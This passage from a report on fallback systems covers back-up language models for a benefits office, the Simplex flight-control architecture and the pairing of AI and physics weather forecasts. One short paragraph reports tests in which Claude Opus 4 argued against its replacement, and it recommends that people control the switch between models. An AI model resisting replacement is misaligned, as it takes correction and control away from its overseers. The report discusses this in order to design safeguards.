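A drill also reveals forgotten uses of a model. When GPT-5.4 was about to be removed from Codex in August, OpenAI told customers in its release notes (*Белешке о издању*) to update their default settings, saved configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. A monthly task could keep calling a retired model for weeks before anyone notices that it has stopped working.

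Neither model should control the switch between them. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and engaged in "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other options. These tests were artificial, but having a person or a simple program do the switching takes little effort.

Finally, the office needs rules, written in advance, for when to replace the back-up, so that the job isn't postponed. It might start looking for a successor when the model's remaining guaranteed life falls below twice the time needed to prepare a new one, when its score on the current-law test drops below the level needed for minimum service, or when an attack works on it much more often than on the primary. It should not replace the primary and the back-up in the same month, because it would then have no familiar system to compare them with. The outgoing primary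 is often the best candidate for the next back-up, because staff already know it and have prompts that work with it, but in a fast-moving market it may not last long in that role. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* shows that by 17 November, a month after GPT-5.5 was due to leave ChatGPT, OpenAI had already reached GPT-6.2.

### Hosted or in-house

An older hosted model is easier to keep because the supplier maintains the machines, but the supplier also decides when it ends.

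An open-weight model on the office's own machines has no retirement date. The office can keep the same weights and software for ten years, though old software accumulates known security flaws. Updating the software fixes the flaws but may change how the model behaves, so the office has to retest the model after each update. The office also has to defend the model against new attacks itself, and needs staff who can repair it at short notice.

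Leading open-weight models may be less capable overall than the best hosted ones, but one could still be good enough for a particular job. If an open-weight model sorts the test claims as accurately as the minimum service requires, its weakness at advanced mathematics doesn't matter. It could be inadequate for work such as finding software vulnerabilities, where the defenders who lost Mythos 5 had no equal substitute.

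After the June withdrawal, Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint suggested that companies consider a mix of leading, older and open-weight models, some in the cloud and some on their own premises. This makes sense for large organisations, but a small office would have to maintain prompts, tests and drills for every model. It would probably do better with one properly tested back-up and a rule-based program in case that fails.

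### What standby computing costs

An older model is not necessarily cheaper to use. Suppliers of hosted models charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. If each claim takes 3,000 tokens to read and 200 to answer, including any reasoning, sorting 10,000 claims with GPT-6 Sol costs $80 at the prices in OpenAI's *Changelog*. The same work costs $160 with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, even at a promotional price that OpenAI guaranteed only until 21 November. For an office that handles 10,000 claims a day, copying 5 percent of them to the older model would cost $8 a day, or about $2,000 over 250 working days.

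In-house capacity costs money whether or not any claims arrive. A year has 8,760 hours, so the annual cost of keeping servers running is

price per server-hour × 8,760 × number of servers

Suppose a suitable server rents for $25 an hour and one server can handle the minimum service. The office wants a second in case the first breaks down. The totals are proportional to the assumed price.

| Arrangement for two servers | Annual cost |
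|---|---|
| Running all year | $438,000 |
| Reserved all year at a quarter of the full price | $109,500, plus the cost of any hours used |
| Running in working hours only (2,000 hours) | $100,000 |
| Rented only for tests and drills (100 hours) | $5,000 |

Reserving the servers saves $328,500 in this example, but there is no saving if the provider charges the full rate for reserved machines. The cheapest arrangement doesn't guarantee that machines will be available when many customers need them at once. Emergency dispatchers need a back-up at all hours, so they have to pay for all 8,760 hours in the year, while the benefits office can switch its servers off at night.

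Running the servers during working hours would cost the office about $98,000 a year more than the hosted back-up, excluding staff, but would protect it against losing both hosted models at once. If the office lost both for ten working days once every ten years, and the in-house model could handle every claim, the extra cost would be about $12 for each of the 85,000 claims kept out of the backlog.

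## Flight control with a simple controller behind a complex one

The back-up models described so far are about as hard to verify as the models they would replace. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by backing up a capable but complex controller, which nobody can prove safe, with one simple enough to verify. A controller is a program that turns sensor readings into commands for the engines, brakes or control surfaces. The complex controller flies the aircraft, and a monitor switches control to the simple one before the complex one can cause harm.

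Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained the reasoning behind it in a 2001 paper, according to Crenshaw (2008). Crenshaw's dissertation applies the idea more widely.

### Two controllers and a monitor

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the architecture's three parts. The high-performance controller may be complex and adaptive, and needs no guarantees. The high-assurance controller has to keep the vehicle stable and safe, even if it drives or flies less well. The monitor tracks the vehicle's state and the high-performance controller's proposed commands, and switches to the high-assurance controller when a command would be unsafe.

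*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting program correct but not a fast one. They run the fast one, prevent it from adding, deleting or changing items, and check in a single pass that the finished list is in order. If the list is late or out of order, the slow program sorts it instead, so the result is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

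His aviation example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, so Boeing added a second controller based on the 747's, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the 777 within the conditions that the second controller can handle. The 747 design made a good back-up because it was simple and engineers understood it thoroughly. An old language model used as a back-up would lack that simplicity, though it may have a long record of use.

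The 2001 paper also argues that simplicity is cheap. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of class slides on the paper, gives Sha's model of reliability. With the constants set to 1, the probability that a program works is

e^(−C/E)

where C is its complexity and E is the effort that goes into it. Suppose a team has 10 units of effort for a program of complexity 1. A single version would be about 90 percent reliable. If the team wrote three versions and took a majority vote, each version would get a third of the effort and be only 74 percent reliable. The vote would be right 83 percent of the time, even if the versions failed independently. A back-up with a tenth of the complexity would reach 95 percent with just 2 units of effort.

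In this model, voting beats a single version once that version would be more than about 96 percent reliable, and flight software has to be far better than that. The case against voting in aircraft therefore depends more on shared faults, such as those Knight and Leveson found, than on the budget. A simple back-up has an advantage at any budget.

Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, and that the simple controller must always run in time. A separate back-up does not automatically meet these conditions. One of his suggestions is to build the simple controller directly into a chip, where operating-system faults cannot affect it.

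### Finding the last safe moment to switch

Engineers first define the states they will accept, such as every state in which the vehicle has not hit anything. In some of these states, no controller can prevent a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour.

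The engineers therefore look for a smaller set of states from which the simple controller can keep the vehicle out of danger from then on. Sha calls this set the recovery region. While the vehicle is moving, the monitor calculates the state each proposed command would lead to next. If that state is inside the recovery region, the command goes through; otherwise, the simple controller takes over while it can still recover the vehicle.

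This reasoning assumes nothing about the complex controller, so engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof. The protection is the same whether a dangerous command comes from a bug, an unfamiliar situation or sabotage. But the proof depends on an accurate description of the vehicle. If the engineers assumed dry roads, the calculated recovery region will be too large on ice.

Take a vehicle moving at 10 m/s towards an obstacle. The simple controller needs 0.5 seconds to take over and can then brake at 2 m/s². The distance it needs is

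speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

which is 5 m + 25 m = 30 m. The monitor must switch when the vehicle is 30 m from the obstacle or earlier. If it checks ten times a second, the vehicle moves 1 m between checks, so at 30.5 m it must switch at once because the next check would come too late.

If the monitor waited for a visible error, the vehicle would crash. At 29 m from the obstacle, the vehicle may be in the middle of its lane and at the permitted speed, but the simple controller can no longer stop it in time. If the monitor waited until 20 m, when the vehicle had plainly failed to slow down, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at more than 6 m/s.

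A longer delay has a similar effect. The last column of the table shows what would happen if engineers designed for a half-second delay and the real delay were longer.

| Real delay | Distance at which the monitor must switch | Result of switching at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 30 m | Stops just in time |
| 1 s | 35 m | Hits the obstacle at 4.5 m/s |
| 2 s | 45 m | Hits it at 7.7 m/s |
| 3 s | 55 m | Hits it at the full 10 m/s |

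Speed matters even more, because doubling it to 20 m/s with a half-second delay raises the distance from 30 m to 110 m.

The recovery region depends on what the back-up can do. Suppose the complex controller could brake at 4 m/s² and would need only 17.5 m to stop. The monitor still has to take control at 30 m, because it can rely only on the back-up's weaker braking. Guaranteeing safety therefore means switching 12.5 m before the complex controller would have to brake.

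Real systems have more dimensions than speed and distance, and engineers may be unable to map the whole recovery region in advance. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the computer repeatedly simulates the back-up's escape manoeuvre from the vehicle's current position. The manoeuvre has to end somewhere safe, which for a car can mean stopping and for an aeroplane may mean flying in a safe circle.

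### A monitor in service

F-16 fighters carry a monitor of this kind, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the system rolled the wings level and pulled up hard. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor noticed the dive and told him by radio three times to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues recount. Simplex includes a working switch as well as a monitor for cases like this, where the instructor saw the problem in time but could not take control.

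### Trials with learned controllers

Auto GCAS shows that the method works with a human pilot. Researchers have also tried it with neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) starts from the problem that current methods cannot certify learned components for aircraft.

Collins Aerospace tested a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground. The network uses camera images to estimate the position of the runway or taxiway centre line, as *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains. Collins surrounded it with several different monitors that used conventional, verifiable algorithms. Such monitors can check whether the network's outputs are consistent and within set bounds, and whether the aircraft is still on the runway. They also had to avoid stopping the aircraft on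 the runway unnecessarily.

In the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi system, the team gave the learned component a simulated defect. The monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. This is good evidence that the parts work together, but weaker evidence of how often the monitors would miss a fault, because the team chose the defect.

Other researchers have simulated the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 for testing automation. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew the simulated X-62 towards another aircraft, and a safety filter had to steer it away. The researchers reported that the tuned filter kept the aircraft safe and within its other limits.

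*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of a similar filter on the real X-62 in September 2024. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. However, a human pilot gave the commands, and the filter blended them with the back-up's commands instead of switching abruptly. A pilot trying to defeat the filter is a fair test, because such filters are meant to work whatever gives the commands. A flight with a learned controller would still be stronger evidence, because it might give rapid or strange commands that no pilot would try.

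Even the back-up can be a neural network if something simple can check its plans. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the back-up's plans during operation instead of verifying the back-up in advance. In the approach Hobbs and colleagues describe, the back-up keeps proposing escape paths, and the computer accepts only those it can confirm are safe. If the back-up finds no new safe path, the vehicle follows the last one. In Mehmood and colleagues' case study of groups of F-16s, the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions.

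### False alarms and switching back

A monitor that switches to the simple controller too readily gives up the complex controller's better performance, but one that switches too late can let the aircraft crash. The designers of Auto GCAS were so concerned about false alarms that they ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

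To find the right moment for Auto GCAS to intervene, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they became uncomfortable. Based on the results, the designers do not count an intervention as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying.

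Frequent checks make it harder to keep false alarms rare. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the monitor will interrupt the flight about every three hours.

A back-up can also cause harm by taking over at the wrong time. If a navigation sensor failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore does not activate when a system that supports it has failed, or during landing or aerial refuelling. This avoids a dangerous manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected at those times.

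After the simple controller takes over, the system needs a rule for when to return control to the complex one. If control returns as soon as the vehicle is back in the safe region, it can switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out equipment and jolts passengers. Designers can prevent this by setting a separate condition for the return. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a person to restart them.

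*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design, once the simple controller takes over, it stays in charge permanently. The paper adds a way to switch back to the neural network and to retrain it after it proposes an unsafe command.

When an office should return to its model depends on why it switched away. After an outage, it could wait until the model had run steadily for a few hours, which might have avoided a second switch-over when OpenAI's services failed again on 23 July. After suspected tampering, waiting doesn't show whether the model is safe to use, so the office should keep it out of service until somebody has found and fixed the fault.

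### What aviation standards accept

The standards body ASTM publishes a standard for this approach, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. Its replacement, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to aircraft more generally, and ASTM lists it as active. The 2021 edition offers monitoring during operation as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. The 2017 edition describes its purpose as helping an applicant provide evidence to the aviation authority, so following the standard does not amount to approval.

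European guidance on machine learning is less settled. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists two proposals. One, from November 2025, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second set of specifications would follow in 2026. The other proposal, from June 2026, is the third version of a concept paper. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. Comments on it closed on 12 August.

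The September paper also contains a principle close to Sha's. Organisations that fully and independently verify an AI tool's outputs may not need to qualify the tool. If they rely on its outputs in safety-related work without such checks, they should qualify it to a level that matches the risk.

### What carries over to language models

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using Simplex in systems that control physical equipment with foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. It stresses that the safe controller need not do everything the advanced one does. This suits essential functions with a defined minimum service. A model that suggests settings for water pumps could work behind a Simplex monitor, because instruments measure pressure and tank levels.

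This design also suits some office work. If a model calculates a benefit payment, a short program can recalculate it from the legal formula and reject a wrong answer, much as Sha's checker rejects a badly sorted list. But no simple check can confirm that a model was right to mark a claim "routine" after reading a letter about someone's illness. Collins raised the same problem in its taxiing work when it asked whether monitors and back-ups can be simpler than the network they guard.

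For such tasks the office has no measure of how close the system is to danger, so the monitor has to judge the quality of the answers. A second model could check the answers for every claim, but it may share the first one's mistakes. People can check them more reliably, but only for a sample of claims.

The office can still calculate how quickly it must notice a fault. Suppose its model develops one, and staff must recheck every suspect claim within ten working days. A back-up handles new claims, so staff can work only on the old ones. At 1,500 a day, they can recheck 15,000 claims, which is as many as the faulty model processes in a day and a half. The office therefore has to notice the fault within a day and a half, just as the vehicle has to begin its switch-over at 30 m.

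Suppose also that staff check 100 randomly chosen claims at the end of each day, that the model normally missorts 1 percent, and that the fault raises this to 5 percent. The office has to choose how many errors in the sample will trigger a switch-over.

| Errors that trigger a switch-over | False alarms in 250 working days | Chance of catching the fault on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | about 20 | 88 percent |
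| 4 or more | about 5 | 74 percent |
| 5 or more | about 1 | 56 percent |

If the first check misses the fault, the second comes after 20,000 suspect claims, which is too many. With the highest threshold, five errors, the office has one false alarm a year but a 44 percent chance of finding the fault too late. A threshold of three lowers that chance to 12 percent, but false alarms would make staff switch to the back-up every two or three weeks. Neither threshold would reliably catch a hidden trigger that affects only a few claims, whereas an aircraft's monitor would stop a dangerous command however rare it was.

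The office can get more time to notice a fault by making recovery faster. If a rule-based program can re-sort 6,000 of each day's 10,000 claims almost immediately, staff have to recheck only 4,000 for each day the fault lasts. The office then has nearly four days to notice the fault and can make three daily checks instead of one. With a trigger of five errors, the chance of finding the fault too late falls from 44 percent to about 8 percent, and the rate of false alarms does not increase.

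## Weather services that run AI and physics-based forecasts side by side

In weather forecasting, the AI model cannot start a forecast without the older, physics-based system, which takes far more computing power to run. This is unlike a Simplex back-up, which is simpler than the controller it protects and which the controller can run without.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that serves 35 nations, began operating its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) said the AIFS would run "side by side" with the physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). On 1 July 2025 the centre added an AI ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the forecast is. It upgraded both the AI and the physics-based systems on 12 May 2026. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes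 the centre's latest addition, experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

The US weather agency NOAA launched three AI-based systems on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). AIGFS makes a single forecast, AIGEFS makes an ensemble of 31 forecasts, and HGEFS combines the AI ensemble with NOAA's physics-based one. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, describe AIGFS as an emulator of NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS). They built it by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model.

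Forecasters at either agency could switch to the physics model at once if the AI model failed, because the physics model already forecasts the same weather every day. This is the highest grade of readiness described earlier, although neither agency presents its physics model as a fallback.

### How each method makes a forecast

Both methods start from an analysis, an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites don't observe everything, so ECMWF combines their observations with a recent short forecast from the physics model (*GraphDOP*, 2024). The more reliable source gets more weight. Suppose the short forecast is 14°C for a town, with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer there reads 17°C, with a typical error of 2°C. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives the forecast four times the weight of the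 reading, so the estimate is 14.6°C. ECMWF's method, called 4D-Var, does something similar for the whole globe, using observations from a 12-hour window.

The IFS starts from the analysis and calculates how air, heat and moisture will move. It divides the atmosphere into 137 layers of boxes, each about 9 km across, solves the equations of physics for each box over a short interval, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast.

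AIFS contains no equations of atmospheric physics. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours ago, as Pinnington (2026) shows in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*. It then uses its own prediction as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The model was trained on past weather by a program that adjusted its parameters to reduce the difference between its predictions and what had happened.

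The record of past weather used for training came mostly from ERA5, a reanalysis. ECMWF created this hourly record of the global atmosphere back to 1940 by running a single version of its physics model and assimilation system over decades of old observations. ECMWF trained the first operational AIFS on data from 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on the daily analyses from 2016 to 2022.

### What the AI model takes from the physics system

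The physics system supplies both the AI model's training data and the starting point of every forecast. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues write in *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (2026) that the operational AIFS "still has a hard dependency on 4D-Var". According to ECMWF, most other AI weather models also rely on ERA5 and the IFS. Daryl Kleist of NOAA said that much of the skill of the agency's AI models comes from training on analysis data, most of which came from older physics-based systems (Jacobs, in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*).

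Because of this dependence, a change to the physics system can make the AI forecasts worse. After ECMWF introduced a new version of the IFS that altered the soil moisture in its analyses, AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault that staff called "Rain Pox". Pinnington explains that AIFS had wrongly learned that wet soil brings rain. ECMWF corrected the soil moisture and retrained AIFS to give it less weight.

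While preparing the May 2026 upgrade of its physics-based system, IFS, ECMWF found that the new version produced more accurate analyses but that its AI system, AIFS, made significantly worse forecasts from them (Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026, *A comparison of observing system experiments*). The analyses differed from those AIFS had been trained on, so ECMWF had to fine-tune it on the new ones. Private developers also have to adapt to IFS upgrades. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), on Google's latest weather model, says that the model's training ran until 30 June 2026 to include data from the upgraded IFS.

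Sharing an analysis also limits how well one system can stand in for the other. If a software fault or missing satellite data spoils the analysis, both forecasts start from the same error. Bormann and colleagues tested the effect of missing observations for two seasons in 2022 and 2023. They withheld one type of observation at a time, such as all readings from stations, balloons and aircraft, and ran both models from the resulting analyses. Both models became less accurate, and AIFS usually lost more accuracy than the IFS. In the tropics, the percentage increase in its error was sometimes double that of the IFS. AIFS still made the more accurate forecasts because its error was much lower to begin with. The physics model can therefore stand in when the AI model fails, but it doesn't protect against a loss of observations.

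### Forecast skill on ordinary days

ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, now forecasts better than its physics-based model, IFS, on most measures. In *Forecast performance 2025*, ECMWF's yearly check of its forecasts, Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS errors were typically 5 to 15 percent lower than those of IFS several days ahead. For rain, AIFS gave between half a day and a full day of extra warning. It also located tropical cyclones more accurately, but forecast them to be too weak.

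Bormann and colleagues found a larger gap, mostly 10 to 25 percent, for winds and pressure patterns in the middle and upper troposphere, the layer where most weather occurs. The test gave AIFS an advantage because the researchers ran the IFS on a 27 km grid, instead of its usual 9 km, to save computing time. Higher up, in the stratosphere, AIFS mostly had larger errors than the IFS.

Evaluations disagree on whether AIFS or the IFS better forecasts wind near the ground. The committee that advises ECMWF on technical matters noted that AIFS did better, especially over Europe. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two 50-member ensembles with weather station readings and found the IFS substantially better at every forecast range. Correcting both statistically narrowed the gap but did not close it. Grid size may explain part of the disagreement, because a station's wind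 depends on nearby hills and coasts that the 31 km grid of AIFS cannot represent. The committee also found that the advantage of AIFS was greatest over flat land.

Newer AI models have since outperformed AIFS. In a test on live data from 1 July to 11 August 2026, upper-air forecasts from Google's WeatherNext 3 were about 10 percent better than those of the AIFS ensemble in the first week. Google ran the test itself, and it covered only six weeks of one summer.

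### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A model trained on past weather might do badly when the weather is more extreme than anything in its training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, against HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from the IFS. They divided the world's land into grid cells and looked for times in 2018 and 2020 when a cell was hotter, colder or windier than it had ever been in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave could account for many of the heat records.

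Most of the AI models beat the physics-based HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts were capped near the most extreme values in the training data. They also tended to make errors on the same events. A second AI model trained on ERA5 would therefore be a weaker fallback for extremes than a physics model.

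Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. AI models that issue a single forecast are often trained to minimise their average squared error, which makes them forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 39°C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 40°C. Such a model would ideally forecast the mean, 38°C, despite the even chance of a record. A single run of a physics model would give either 36°C or 40°C, so it would sometimes forecast the record.

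Wessel and colleagues instead compared whole ensembles, using heat records from 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble. The share was 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for WeatherGen, both of which are AI ensembles. During the July heatwave, London was hotter than in every IFS forecast made 36 and 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave the temperature it reached a substantial probability.

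The size of the advantage depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Those figures come from checks against ECMWF's own analyses, which the AI models had also trained on. When checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles missed 50 to 52 percent of records and the IFS missed 62 to 63 percent. The results against ERA5 were mixed.

Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to struggle with record-breaking weather in much the same way, since they learn from the same data. But Wessel and colleagues found that AI ensembles handled record heat in 2022 better than the physics ensemble did. They tested only one year and one variable, and say it remains open whether AI models can forecast cyclones or rainfall beyond anything on record. Because that is unresolved and AIFS forecasts cyclones that are too weak, the case for relying on the physics model is stronger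 in storms than in heatwaves.

Services can also improve the physics forecasts with little effort. A standard statistical correction, fitted to two years of old forecasts, cut the share of heat records the IFS ensemble missed to between 9 and 16 percent. But the corrected ensemble predicted nearly 40 percent more records than occurred, so a service that relied on it would issue more false warnings.

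### Computing and energy

Once trained, an AI model runs quickly and uses little energy. ECMWF estimates that AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than the IFS, and says the AI ensemble is more than ten times faster. NOAA's AIGFS finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes. The last three rows of the table give figures relative to the physics-based system, which counts as 100. The figure for NOAA's ensemble comes from WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*.

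| | Physics-based system | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing at ECMWF | 9 km | 31 km |
| Vertical levels at ECMWF | 137 | 13 |
| Energy per ECMWF forecast | 100 | about 0.1 |
| Computing for one NOAA forecast | 100 | 0.3 |
| Computing for the NOAA ensemble | 100 | 9 |

The two systems produce different outputs. Based on their grid spacing and number of levels, the IFS calculates the weather at roughly 125 times as many points as the version of AIFS in the table, which ran until May 2026.

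The comparison also leaves out training and the production of training data. Kleist noted that NOAA's savings do not include the energy used in training. Producing the training data took far more. Pinnington lists 15 billion for producing ERA5 and 180,000 for running one high-resolution physics forecast. If both figures are in the same unit, producing ERA5 was equivalent to running about 83,000 forecasts, which would take more than a century at two a day. ECMWF produced ERA5 once and many developers have used it since, so each AI model's share of that total is small, but none of them would have had the data without a working physics model.

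### What cutting the physics model would lose

An agency short of money could make several different cuts, with very different effects on the AI forecasts.

ECMWF could stop running long physics-based forecasts and still produce its analysis, because 4D-Var needs only short ones. AIFS would continue as before. Regional weather services would lose data they depend on, because the IFS supplies the conditions at the edges of their more detailed local models, as *Beyond Resolution* (2025) notes. Forecasters would also lose a daily comparison between two differently built models, which makes it easier to recognise a fault such as rain far from any weather system when only one model shows it.

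Running the physics model on a coarser grid would save money but make the analyses less detailed. Wessel and colleagues found that AI models tuned on ECMWF's detailed analyses reproduce mountain temperature patterns that ERA5 smooths out. Models trained on less detailed analyses would probably lose such patterns. The switch might also disrupt existing AI models until their developers retrained them, as the May upgrade did.

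If ECMWF made an analysis once a day instead of every 12 hours, forecasters would sometimes have to use an AI forecast that started 12 hours earlier. Bormann and colleagues estimate the AI model's advantage at about half a day for five-day forecasts in the northern hemisphere, so a 12-hour delay would cancel it.

Retiring the whole physics-based system would stop AIFS the same day, because AIFS starts its forecasts from that system's analyses. Other countries' analyses might replace ECMWF's, but AIFS did badly even with a new version of the analyses it was trained on. Developers also could not train AIFS on new weather, and Zhang and colleagues note that AI models tend to perform worse the further the weather is from their training years.

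Neither ECMWF nor NOAA appears to have published an estimate of how long it would take to rebuild a retired physics model. If staff had kept the code and the computers, they might restart it within weeks, but after several years a rebuild seems more likely to take years than months. The previous version of the IFS was in use for 18 months, so at that pace a copy stored for six years would be four upgrades behind. It also could not use satellites launched in the meantime. ECMWF is already adapting the IFS to the next generation of supercomputers, according to its *Newsletter No. 186*, and the stored copy would need the same work. The people who understood it might have left.

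### The case for running both

The agencies say they intend to keep both kinds of model. A US National Weather Service spokesperson told CBS News that the AI models supplement the physics-based ones and are not meant to replace them (Jacobs). ECMWF describes AIFS as a complement to its physics models and is exploring hybrids. Zhang and colleagues call it "vital" to fund and run both, and Sebastian Engelke, one of the team, said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events (KIT, 2026). ECMWF and NOAA might be reluctant to give up physics models they have spent decades on, but they also built the AI systems that would replace them.

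NOAA's hybrid ensemble is evidence that the two are worth more together. In early tests it consistently beat both the AI ensemble and the physics-based one, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). Some of the gain may come simply from having more forecasts, but averaging also helps when two models make different mistakes. If two forecasts have typical errors of the same size s, and the correlation between their errors is r, the typical error of their average is

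s × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

The average is about 11 percent more accurate than either forecast when the correlation is 0.6 and no more accurate when it is 1, so a second model that works the same way as the first adds little.

An AI forecast model depends on part of the physics system, so only the rest of that system's budget can count as the cost of a fallback. Suppose the physics system costs 100 million euros a year, of which 60 million pays for the analysis and the short forecasts behind it, 10 million for reanalysis and 30 million for the long forecasts. The AI model depends on the first two, so retiring the fallback while keeping the AI model would save at most 30 million. That 30 million also pays for the hybrid forecasts and the data that regional services use. The cost of keeping the fallback on standby is what remains after subtracting the value of those uses. Whether that cost is worth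 paying is a break-even question, like the one over the US ground-radio back-up to satellite navigation.

The benefits office depends on its staff in the same way, on a smaller scale. Staff who sort claims by hand are the fallback for the model, and the office also uses their decisions as the correct answers to test the model and to retrain it when the rules change. If the office dismissed all of them, it could no longer check the model or replace it.

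### Forecasting straight from observations

Researchers at ECMWF are trying to end the AI model's dependence on the physics system with an approach called AI-DOP, in which a model learns from past observations to predict later ones and never uses an analysis. Boucher and colleagues argue that this could improve forecasts as well as save money. The assimilation behind ERA5 used less than 5 percent of the available observations, and they cite an estimate that better starting conditions could extend useful forecasts by four to five days, compared with one to two days from a better forecast model.

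ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype of the method that already runs every day in real time. It reads the last 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks and can deliver a forecast within minutes of the latest observations. Training data may become independent too. Researchers have used a related model to make a trial reanalysis of 1981 to 2022, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*.

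The forecasts are good near the ground and weaker higher up. *AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, compared an earlier version with observations from June 2022, alongside the IFS running at the same coarse resolution. That version's near-ground temperature error started at 1.8°C, compared with 2.4°C for the IFS, and stayed lower until the fourth day. In the upper air outside the tropics, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, then the IFS was better. Errors were higher in winter months.

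This progress makes it plausible that the dependence will end, but it has not yet. The prototype uses only some of the available observations, and its developers are still working out how it should handle instrument failures and new satellites. It also receives its observations through the same processing system as 4D-Var, so a fault in that system could affect the physics model, AIFS and the prototype together.

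If AI-DOP succeeds, the physics system will be less necessary and its funding harder to justify. In the example above, the AI forecasts would no longer need the 70 million euros spent on analysis and reanalysis, so the agency would have to justify the full 100 million by the physics system's remaining uses as a check, a product and a fallback. It would be wise to keep the physics system until the new method has worked through a few winters and the loss of a major satellite, because a physics model is much easier to keep than to rebuild.

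## Power and water systems that return to manual control

When an AI weather model fails, forecasters can turn to a physics-based forecast that is already running. Operators of a waterworks or power grid have less time, because their pumps, valves and breakers (the switches that connect and disconnect power lines) need constant control. The computers and controllers that run this equipment are called operational technology. If an AI model in these systems fails, either conventional automation takes over or people operate the equipment by hand.

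### Where AI sits in a plant

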